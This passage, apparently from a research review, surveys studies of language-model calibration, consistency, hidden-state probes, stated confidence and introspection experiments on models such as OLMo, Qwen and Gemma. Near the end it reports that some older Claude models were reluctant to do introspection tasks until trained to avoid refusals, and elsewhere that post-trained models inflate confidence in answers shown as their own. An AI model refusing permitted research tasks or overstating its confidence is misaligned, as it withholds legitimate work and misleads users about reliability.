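Arithmetic seems to differ because its test questions resemble its training questions. The held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training data included multiplication by longer numbers and addition of one-digit numbers. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency again. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. On individual questions too, the less a test question resembled the training questions, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather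 than its accuracy.

On science and medicine, the models' confidence at first followed consistency more than accuracy, even on the training questions. With more training, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on those questions but kept following consistency on the held-out topics. On arithmetic, this initial phase of following consistency was very short.

The last layer directly determines the answer probabilities, so a probe there might simply pick up consistency from the output. The group therefore retrained everything with the probe at the middle layer. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still tracked consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, it had tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, but that difference almost disappeared. This suggests that a trained model contains information about consistency well before the output.

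Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state, and accuracy tracking "third-person", because the model learns its record on familiar topics as an observer could. The "third-person" label fits well, since accuracy tracking takes the same shortcut as a probe that relies only on a model being better at geography than at chess. The "first-person" label is less certain, because the experiment did not test whether another model could predict the same consistency from the question. If one model answers a question inconsistently, others may well do so too.

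### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that some errors are hard to detect from hidden states because the model may compute them in much the same way as right answers. In its example, a base model learns from text in which "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together. This association produces a right answer when the model is asked where Obama studied and a wrong one when it is asked where he was born.

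They tested the idea on two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To see how much an answer depended on the person named, they blocked later positions in the text from using the hidden states at the name, then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if this shift was larger than the average for right answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. In an unassociated error, the model had produced a plausible name or date while using little of what it had learned about the person.

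Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well different signals separate each kind from right answers.

| Llama-3-8B (AUROC) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

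The results for Mistral-7B were similar, with the probe's score falling from 0.92 to 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, and only weakly reflect whether the result is true.

The paper's method of sorting errors somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It put an error in the associated group if the error depended on the person's name as much as a typical right answer does, which guaranteed some internal resemblance to right answers. However, the paper reports the same overlap in other measurements that played no part in the sorting. The resemblance is not complete, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance.

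The first column warrants as much suspicion as the second, because page views predict unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model. Much of the probe's 0.93 may therefore come from detecting that a person is obscure.

Associated errors also made up a larger share of Llama's errors about more famous people. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so the associated share of all errors rose from about 1% to about 29%. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, which would make associated errors more common in practice than in the full dataset.

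Training does not easily remove the problem. The group fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it had got wrong while keeping its right answers. It refused 82% of new errors of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors.

A model does not necessarily repeat an associated error every time. Tan and colleagues also measured how scale affects repeated errors, using nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Scale alone therefore removes many of the errors that checking for consistency would have caught, but leaves repeated errors such as the Chicago answer.

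Their probes still did better on repeated errors than a pure consistency signal could. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset separated repeated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, and probes moved between science and trivia questions reached 0.69 to 0.79. Entropy is near chance or worse on these errors, so the probes must have detected something else.

The signal need not come from self-monitoring, because other models can supply most of it. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.825 for the model's repeated errors on science questions. When other models read the same questions and answers, a probe on the smaller Llama3.2-3B scored 0.813 and one on Llama3.1-70B scored 0.874. Adding Qwen's hidden states to those of Llama3.1-70B raised the score only to 0.879. Different models also tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same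 mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a repeated error. A second model is therefore a better check on the Chicago answer than the first model's own hidden states.

### When the verdict and the answer key disagree

Repeating an answer is different from judging it to be true. Tan and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers, and used the probability of "True" as a score. The AUROC for separating repeated errors from right answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. At the upper end, a model often scores its repeated errors below its right answers, even though it gives those errors every time.

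Lu designed an experiment to separate self-judgement from correctness. Four post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given film character. For every question, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one right and one wrong, discarding questions without a usable answer of each kind. The model then judged each answer with Yes or No. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to one verdict in both cases.

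Every answer is then right or wrong, and endorsed or rejected. The counts for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics show how often the two labels conflict.

| Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answers | 1,719 | 588 |

The model endorsed 93% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B instead tended to reject its own answers on film questions, endorsing only 33% of the right ones and 11% of the wrong ones. Self-judgement was informative in both cases, but much less reliable than the models' high probabilities suggest.

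The decisive comparison is between right answers the model rejected and wrong answers it endorsed. A signal for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, while a signal for self-judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. The two signals match on all other answers, so those answers can't be used to distinguish them.

Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict, and averaged these states within each of the four groups. The difference between two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states, and projecting a new hidden state onto that direction gives a score. Lu's two main directions are:

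self-judgement = ½ [(right endorsed − right rejected) + (wrong endorsed − wrong rejected)]

correctness = ½ [(right endorsed − wrong endorsed) + (right rejected − wrong rejected)]

A researcher who compares clear successes with clear failures is comparing right answers the model endorsed with wrong answers it rejected. These groups differ in both correctness and self-judgement, and the data don't show which accounts for the difference in the signal.

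Lu then fitted each direction on one subject and tested it on the conflicting answers in the other. Doing this both ways in four models gave eight tests. The self-judgement direction predicted endorsement in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance in every test, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. Two further sets of multiple-choice questions, not used for fitting, gave the same pattern.

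An AUROC well below 0.5 means the correctness direction ranked the conflicting answers by the model's verdict. This can happen if the correctness and verdict directions overlap, so that moving towards "correct" also means moving towards "endorsed". When the two conflict, the stronger one determines the ranking. A simpler direction, which Lu fitted from right and wrong answers without using the verdicts, also ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests. Controlling for answer length and token probability did not change the result, so the direction does not just measure how likely the answer's text was.

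The test used only conflicting answers, which are exactly those on which the verdict is wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the same direction predicts correctness in ordinary use. The model must also have given both a right and a wrong answer to each question across samples, which excludes cases where it answers "Chicago" every time. Lu tested only directions between averages, so a more flexible probe might still detect correctness. Tan and colleagues' probes, which were small neural networks, may have done so on repeated errors.

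Following the verdict is still useful for weak calibration. In the table above, endorsed answers were right 55% of the time and rejected answers 22% of the time, in a sample constructed so that half the answers were right.

Stated confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two question sets, confidence ratings given as verbal labels predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

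A model that withheld every answer below some level of stated confidence would produce such a gap even if its confidence reflected only correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted the later choice, but its ability to predict correctness fell close to chance.

Some evidence suggests that models represent uncertainty and error partly separately. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into simpler features. Suppressing features related only to uncertainty reduced accuracy, whereas suppressing most features related only to wrong answers changed almost nothing. Using just three features to predict correctness and select which questions to answer raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of the questions answered. But all three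 features were related to both uncertainty and error, so they are not evidence of a correctness signal independent of uncertainty.

### When answer scores are proper evidence

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which a model's preference for an answer is the right thing to measure when estimating whether the answer is correct. The paper uses a theory from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence, which defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence behind it.

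Consider a choice between A and B. Let Δ be the true evidence, positive when A is correct and negative when B is. The decision-maker has access only to a noisy version:

d = Δ + ε

It chooses A if d is positive and B if d is negative. The size of d then determines how likely the choice is to be correct. In the simplest case, Δ is either +S or −S with equal probability and the noise ε is normal with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives:

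P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2S|d|/σ²))

Researchers can't observe d inside a language model, so Kumaran and colleagues use the difference between the model's output scores for A and B. With only two options, this difference also determines output consistency. A difference of 0 gives each answer 50% and a consistency of 0, while a difference of 4 gives one answer 98% and a consistency of 0.87. Any test of whether score differences are proper evidence in these tasks therefore also tests consistency.

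The theory predicts that as questions get easier, confidence will rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones, a pattern that a mere preference score need not show. An error on an easy question occurs only when noise outweighs strong evidence, usually by a small margin. With σ = 1, raising S from 0.5 to 2 increases the average size of d on right answers from 1.01 to 2.06, but reduces it on errors from 0.64 to 0.37. The theory also predicts that, among equally hard questions, answers with larger score differences will be right more often.

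Kumaran and colleagues tested four vision-capable models on simple visual choices, such as which of two patches has higher contrast. A model gives the same output for the same image, so they varied irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of visual noise, to serve as ε. Confidence on errors fell, as predicted, in every combination of model and task they analysed except one, where it was flat.

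In another test, this time of memory, models had to say which of two cities has the larger population. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. As the population ratio increased, its score difference rose for correct answers and fell for wrong ones, as the theory predicts. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern more strongly. But the score difference was still a weak guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of only 0.59 in both models.

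On harder questions about blurred scenes with several objects, the score difference still predicted correctness, even after accounting for the amount of blur. But confidence on errors stayed flat or rose as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as unresolved. Blur removes information without favoring either answer, so it's unclear what evidence the model is using or what the theory should predict.

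The theory therefore supports using answer scores when the model weighs the evidence that determines the right answer and its errors come from noise around that evidence. The Chicago answer violates this condition. In an example about memory, Kumaran and colleagues describe a model that should judge how often it met an item during an experiment but can't separate this from how familiar the item is in general. Its decision variable becomes:

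d = Δ(task) + Δ(other) + ε

For Obama's birthplace, the task evidence would be what the model has learned about the birth, and the other evidence its general association of Obama with Chicago. If that association is strong enough, d is large and points to the wrong city. The score may then reliably indicate which city the model associates with Obama, but mislead anyone who reads it as confidence about the birthplace. The city-population results don't rule out such cases, because they show only that confidence on errors falls on average as the choice gets easier. A minority of errors could still be strong and stable.

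Even where the theory holds, the raw score must be mapped to success rates before it is calibrated, because the tests depend only on the order of the scores.

### How far consistency can carry calibration

A variation on the earlier worked example shows how well consistency alone can track correctness. A model again answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. On 600 of the questions, it gives the same answer on every attempt, and 480 of those answers (80%) are right. On the other 400, its answers vary, and 120 of the answers it settles on (30%) are right.

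If the model assigns 80% to repeated answers and 30% to varying ones, it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.75 and its resolution is 0.06, six times that of the signal in the earlier example. This is more than enough for weak calibration, although the model can distinguish true answers from false ones only by how consistently it gives them.

The 120 repeated errors all receive 80% confidence. Any confidence score based only on consistency must give them the same value as the 480 repeated right answers. The AUROC among repeated answers is therefore exactly 0.5, and neither a better mapping nor more samples can improve it.

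If the trend Tan and colleagues found continues, the problem will grow as models improve. Suppose a larger model gives repeated answers to 900 of the questions, with 780 right and the same 120 wrong. On the remaining 100 it gets 30 right. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 81%, but repeated errors now make up 63% of its mistakes instead of 30%. The AUROC of consistency has fallen from 0.75 to 0.67, because most of the errors it could detect are gone.

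Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. On a subject full of popular misconceptions, perhaps only half of the first model's repeated answers would be right. If it kept assigning them 80% confidence, it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points, and its consistency would not reveal the problem. A record of past results on that subject could correct the average confidence, as the trained models of Yax and colleagues learned to do for questions close to their training data. But this would lower confidence in every repeated answer on the subject, right or wrong. To single out the Chicago answer, a model needs information beyond consistency, such as a separate judgement that sometimes rejects an answer the model keeps repeating.

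## Why training on text could produce such a signal

Base models that answer directly are usually well calibrated, although nobody trains them for calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, the number that training reduces. Miscalibration raises the loss, so training should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. This matters for the hypothesis because a model can make the correction only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

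### How miscalibration raises the loss

The loss on a piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that text. Take a set of questions on which a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every way of wording it, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we ignore the wording and treat all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is:

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

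If the model lowered its favored answer to 60% and raised everything else in proportion, the loss would be:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

The saving of 0.023 stays the same however many other answers and wordings there are, because the change leaves their relative probabilities alone.

A language model can't make this change by adjusting a single number, because it only outputs probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time and with "The" 60% of the time, and half of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris, so 70% of all its answers name Paris. To bring that total down to 60%, the model has to lower the probability of opening with "Paris" to about 34%, raise the probability of opening with "The" to about 66%, and make Paris less likely in the answers that begin with "The". The size of each change depends on how often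 each opening leads to Paris, so the model needs an estimate of the answer it will eventually give.

### Calibration over classes of meaning

To state this precisely, Nakkiran's group uses a rule B that sorts possible answers into classes. Usually each class holds all the answers with the same meaning. For a question x, the model's probability for class k is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers z in that class:

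π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over every z that B puts in class k

The model's confidence c is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. The model is calibrated with respect to B if, for every c, the most likely class is correct for a fraction c of the questions where its confidence is c.

The correction in the example multiplies the probability of every wording of the favored answer by the same factor, about 0.64, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In general, the factor is e^τ(c), where τ is a function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level. Write p_τ for the corrected model. The group proves that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no such correction lowers its average loss:

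average loss of p ≤ average loss of p_τ, for every τ

To see why, we can look at the questions the model answers with confidence c, and call the fraction it gets right a. If a correction changes the confidence to c′, the loss is −(a ln c′ + (1 − a) ln(1 − c′)), plus a part that does not depend on c′. This is smallest when c′ = a, so the original confidence is already the best exactly when c = a, which is the definition of calibration. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these corrections could hardly improve its loss.

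### What remains a conjecture

To get from the theorem to the conclusion that training produces a calibrated model, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every improvement of this kind that it could easily learn. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require training to find the best possible model. They have only partial support for it, from a theorem that Błasiok and others published in 2024 about neural networks slightly larger than needed to represent the correction.

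The last step in the argument is that the correction is easy for a model that can estimate its own answers. The group proves that a small addition to the model could compute the corrected probabilities, provided the model can tell at each point in the text how likely its answer is to end in the favored class. This shows that the correction is simple to represent, but not that training would find it.

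The argument leads to a testable prediction that a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. Testing whether it can learn this doesn't require an answer key, because the target is the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. The prediction runs in only one direction, so finding that a model is calibrated does not prove that it can predict its own answers.

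The same reasoning may explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident while base language models are not. To improve accuracy, developers often keep training classifiers after the loss on new images has started to rise. When training language models, they monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### How well the prediction holds

Nakkiran's group ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples. The researchers asked for answers in three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. They estimated each model's confidence from 50 sampled answers per question.

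Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated when they answered with multiple-choice letters. The newer result still fits the theory, because a weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it usually gets wrong.

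The group tested the proposed cause more directly with small adapters, which are sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. They used five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles on GSM8K, for 15 cases in total. Each adapter learned to immediately give the final answer that the model would have reached in its usual way. The researchers then measured how far the adapter's predicted distribution was from the model's real one. Models whose answers were easy to predict had lower calibration error, as the theory predicts.

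The evidence for this relationship comes from a few cases and one set of problems. Prediction gaps were large only when models reasoned step by step, or when the smallest model answered in sentences. The result therefore mostly reflects the difference between direct and step-by-step answers, which also differ in other ways. The smallest model's result is more informative, because its answers in sentences were hard to predict and it lost calibration in that style, while the larger models did not.

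### What post-training does to calibration

Training by reward does not push a model to keep accurate probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. A calibrated model, which gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A reward for right answers therefore favors the overconfident model, even though the pretraining loss favors the calibrated one.

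Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers and uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO trains it to prefer one answer over another. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two, as the theory predicts, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

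Post-trained models also use a chat format that base models don't, and this could itself harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the format from that of post-training, using six pairs of base and post-trained models. The researchers gave the models four-option MMLU exam questions and compared the probability assigned to each option's letter with how often that option was right. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt. Adding the chat format raised the error to 0.22, so most of the increase came from post-training itself.

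Post-training damages some models' calibration more than others'. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question, though Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early and put nearly all their probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options as they reasoned, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller's group suspects that differences in training methods explain this, but can't test it because the developers don't publish enough detail.

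### Why step-by-step reasoning is a special case

A model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has done the working, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration in that case. Nakkiran's group found that base models lost calibration on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, although they were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they answered at once.

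The base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong, so that answer's share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. The theory predicts that calibration can fail in these cases, but it does not predict in which direction.

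Müller's group reports a different result for long scientific answers. They sampled ten answers per prompt from post-trained and reasoning models, on seven datasets ranging from factual recall to postgraduate science. Agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, even after long reasoning, but the other three measures they tried, including stated confidence, were not.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and a two-way verdict may be easier to predict than an open numerical answer. They also summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, which would be perfect even for a model that was 20 percentage points too confident at every level. However, they examined the calibration curves as well, so their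 finding is evidence that something other than the proposed mechanism can keep answers calibrated. The theory allows for this because it describes only one way calibration can arise.

### Predicting an answer without judging it

The theory requires a model to estimate which answers it will give, but not whether they are right. The confidence in all these tests is a form of output consistency, so it can't expose errors the model repeats, such as the Chicago answer.

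The training loss compares the model's probabilities with what people wrote in the training text. If most of them wrote the right answer, the probabilities the model gives its answers move towards its real success rates. This works on average over many questions, which is enough for weak calibration.

The theory supports the idea that the signal is about the model, because an estimate of a model's own answers is by definition about that model. But the signal need not be privileged information. In the adapter experiment, each adapter predicted the answers of the model it was attached to, and nobody checked whether an adapter on a different model would have predicted them equally well.

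The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. If half the people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model reduces its loss by making that mistake half the time. A model can still be calibrated on several subjects if it can tell them apart, because it can learn a different correction for each. But the four test sets contain ordinary questions, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar or misleading ones.

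### From calibrated answers to stated confidence

The theory and experiments from Nakkiran's group do not cover stated confidence. A model whose sampled answers are calibrated might still state any number when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both kinds of calibration on the same models. The table gives the calibration error for the probability of each option's letter and for the percentage the model stated when asked about each option in turn.

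| Calibration error on MMLU | Base: letter probability | Base: stated percentage | Post-trained: letter probability | Post-trained: stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

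Stated percentages were less well calibrated than letter probabilities in every model, base or post-trained. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the letter probabilities for one question must add up to 100%, while a model that judges each option separately can state 90% for all four. Even so, the stated percentages had an error of 0.35 to 0.52 in most of the base models, which shows that good calibration in a model's answers doesn't carry over to what it says about them.

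P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, seems to do better, but a low calibration error can be misleading. The Gemma 3 4B base model had a calibration error of only 0.02. One option in four is right, so a model that gave 25% to every option would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's Brier score was 0.188, so its P(True) carried almost no information. The Llama 3.1 70B base model had a similar calibration error of 0.03 but a Brier score of 0.10, so it did distinguish right options from wrong ones.

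The loss also helps explain why a model's stated confidence can be inaccurate. When a base model predicts a statement of confidence, the loss rewards it for matching what human writers put there. A writer who says "I'm 90% sure" is describing their own knowledge, which may be much better or worse than the model's. Training on text therefore rewards the model for learning how people express confidence, but does not directly reward it for making the number match its own accuracy.

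Some of the evidence fits this account. Müller and colleagues found that models stated only a few different values, most of them high, and that in post-trained models without long reasoning these values were unrelated to accuracy. They link the pattern to the training data and post-training, but they didn't trace the values back to particular texts. Imitation is therefore a plausible explanation that nobody has yet tested directly.

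Imitating human hedging could produce some real calibration. People probably hedge more about obscure subjects, and models also make more mistakes on these. A model that copied this pattern would sound less sure when it was more likely to be wrong, without using any signal about its own processing. Researchers who find that a model's hedging predicts its errors therefore need to rule out imitation before concluding that the model monitors itself.

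Post-training also biases models toward confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with an answer and varied only whether the answer appeared as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, when the answer appeared as the model's reply, P(True) was 0.16 higher, and confidence in words such as "high" or "very low", converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 higher. The answers were identical in both conditions, so this extra confidence can't reflect better evidence that they were right.

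### When signals of correctness appear

If training on text produces a signal of correctness, researchers should be able to watch it develop by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A few developers publish their checkpoints.

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict from the question whether a checkpoint would answer correctly, using six sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and programming. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average AUROC was 0.76 at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 200,000 training steps, and stayed between 0.75 and 0.79 at later checkpoints. A probe trained at that first checkpoint still scored 0.75 on the last one, so the signal it detected was present early and changed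 little.

The probe may have detected the difficulty of the question. It was a small neural network that read hidden states from every layer, including the first, which only encodes the words, so it could have learned from the text which questions are hard. A linear probe reached only 0.58 at the one checkpoint where the researchers report the comparison. They didn't test a classifier that reads only the question or one that reads another model's hidden states, so the results can't show that the signal is about OLMo itself rather than the question.

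Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, provide a better control by comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoints. They tested OLMo 3 7B and 32B and another open model, Marin 8B, on trivia questions over the course of training. In the later checkpoints, the consistency of a model's answers predicted their correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. But an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers predicted the later checkpoints' correctness almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. Most of the apparent self-knowledge was therefore information about which questions are easy, which doesn't change during training.

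The group then looked only at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. A signal that follows the model's own knowledge should be higher in the checkpoint that answered correctly. With improvements and losses weighted equally, consistency was higher in that checkpoint in about 65% of cases for OLMo 3 7B, 63% for Marin 8B and 68% for OLMo 3 32B. The signal changes with what the model knows, but only weakly.

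Even this part need not come from inside the later checkpoint, because the two checkpoints give different answers and the right one may be recognizable from outside. When an earlier checkpoint scored the later ones' answers by its own likelihood of giving them, it scored the right answer higher in about 61% of cases for OLMo 3 7B and 64% for the other two models. The later checkpoints' own consistency identified the right answer about four percentage points more often in both OLMo models and slightly less often in Marin. The OLMo advantage is about as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found between different models.

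Wang's group also trained adapters to state calibrated confidence, because the base checkpoints did badly when simply asked for it. An adapter trained on OLMo 3 7B after 10% of pretraining scored an AUROC of 0.86 on that checkpoint and 0.87 on the finished base model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model. The adapter trained on the finished model scored only 0.67 on the early checkpoint. Usable information was therefore available early and lasted, and later training added information that the early model lacked.

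The adapters took both the question and the answer as input and were trained on labelled examples. Their results show that a model can learn to report the information, as with Kadavath's P(IK), but not that pretraining teaches it to. The early information may also be mostly about question difficulty, which would explain why it lasts so well.

### When models learn to notice changes in themselves

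In other studies, researchers alter a model's hidden states and ask the model about the change. These experiments show when a model becomes able to report on part of its internal state, though they don't test whether its answers are correct.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and added a large vector to its hidden states at one of them. They then compared how often a linear probe and the model's own answer identified that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

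| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to read long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without post-training. But the second result depends on the set-up. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time.

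They also ran the probe on the untrained network, with random weights, and it identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Part of this signal therefore comes from the way the network passes information between positions, not from training. Studies of correctness need the same check, because a successful probe on a trained model doesn't show that training created the signal it detects. The earliest checkpoints in the studies by Liu's and Wang's groups had already had a good deal of training.

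Two further studies of OLMo-3.1-32B seem to disagree about when in training such reports begin. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the model's activations on one of two sentences and asked it which sentence was affected. The base model already did better than chance, and accuracy exceeded 95% after every later stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base model often answered yes even when no vector had been added. False reports fell to about zero, with some true ones remaining, only after DPO.

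This may be because choosing between two sentences only requires a model to compare them, whereas a yes-or-no question also requires it to decide how strong a signal must be before it says yes. Base models seem to set that threshold poorly. The researchers tried several kinds of training on OLMo and found that the improvement depended on comparing preferred with rejected answers, since fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did not help. The kind of training that damaged calibration in Mistral-7B thus made OLMo's reports about injected concepts more reliable. Post-training can also hide an ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some older Claude models were reluctant to do such tasks and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

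### Introspection without explicit training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, claim to explain how models learn to introspect without explicit training. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning a finished model, Qwen3-8B. On 500 prompts, they trained it to produce a label chosen at random from 50 as the first or second word of its reply. When they then asked it questions that had not appeared in the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", it named the trained label more often than it had before fine-tuning.

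This shows that a model can use something it learned in one form to answer a question in another, which hardly requires self-monitoring. The model had learned to associate each prompt with a label, and a question about its first word triggered the same association, which is roughly how Naphade and colleagues explain the result. They also limited its output to the 50 labels, which made the task easier. The labels were random, so the experiment provides no evidence about correctness, and it did not involve pretraining.

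The same paper reports that commercial and open models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a later word in a reply and the choice a model would make after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. The result is relevant to Nakkiran's theory because the theory depends on models being able to estimate their own answers. But the group tested only finished models, most of them with extensive post-training, so the comparison can't show whether the ability came from learning to predict text.

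## Whether the model uses the signal in its reports and choices

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that has no effect on what the model does. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its answers. Probes could predict the rating from hidden states at many points in the prompt, but at some of those points, changing the hidden state did not change the rating. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

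They mostly do this in five ways.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a chosen direction to a hidden state, such as the average for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones | The output responds to movement in that direction |
| Patching | Damage part of the input, then restore one undamaged hidden state | That state holds enough information to bring back some of the behavior |
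| Ablation | Replace one hidden state with an average over many questions | The behavior depends on that state |
| Swapping | Put the hidden state from one question into the model's run on another | The state carries something that can be separated from its original question |
| Attention blocking | Stop one position in the text from reading another | Information travels between the two positions |

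Negative results are harder to interpret. Ablating a state may have no effect because another state holds the same information, and blocking attention may fail if earlier layers have already moved the information to other token positions.

### Confidence forms before the request for it

Gemma answered about 7,900 trivia questions and got 77.4% right. Each question and Gemma's answer then went into a new prompt, followed by a line break and instructions to choose, without any reasoning, one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

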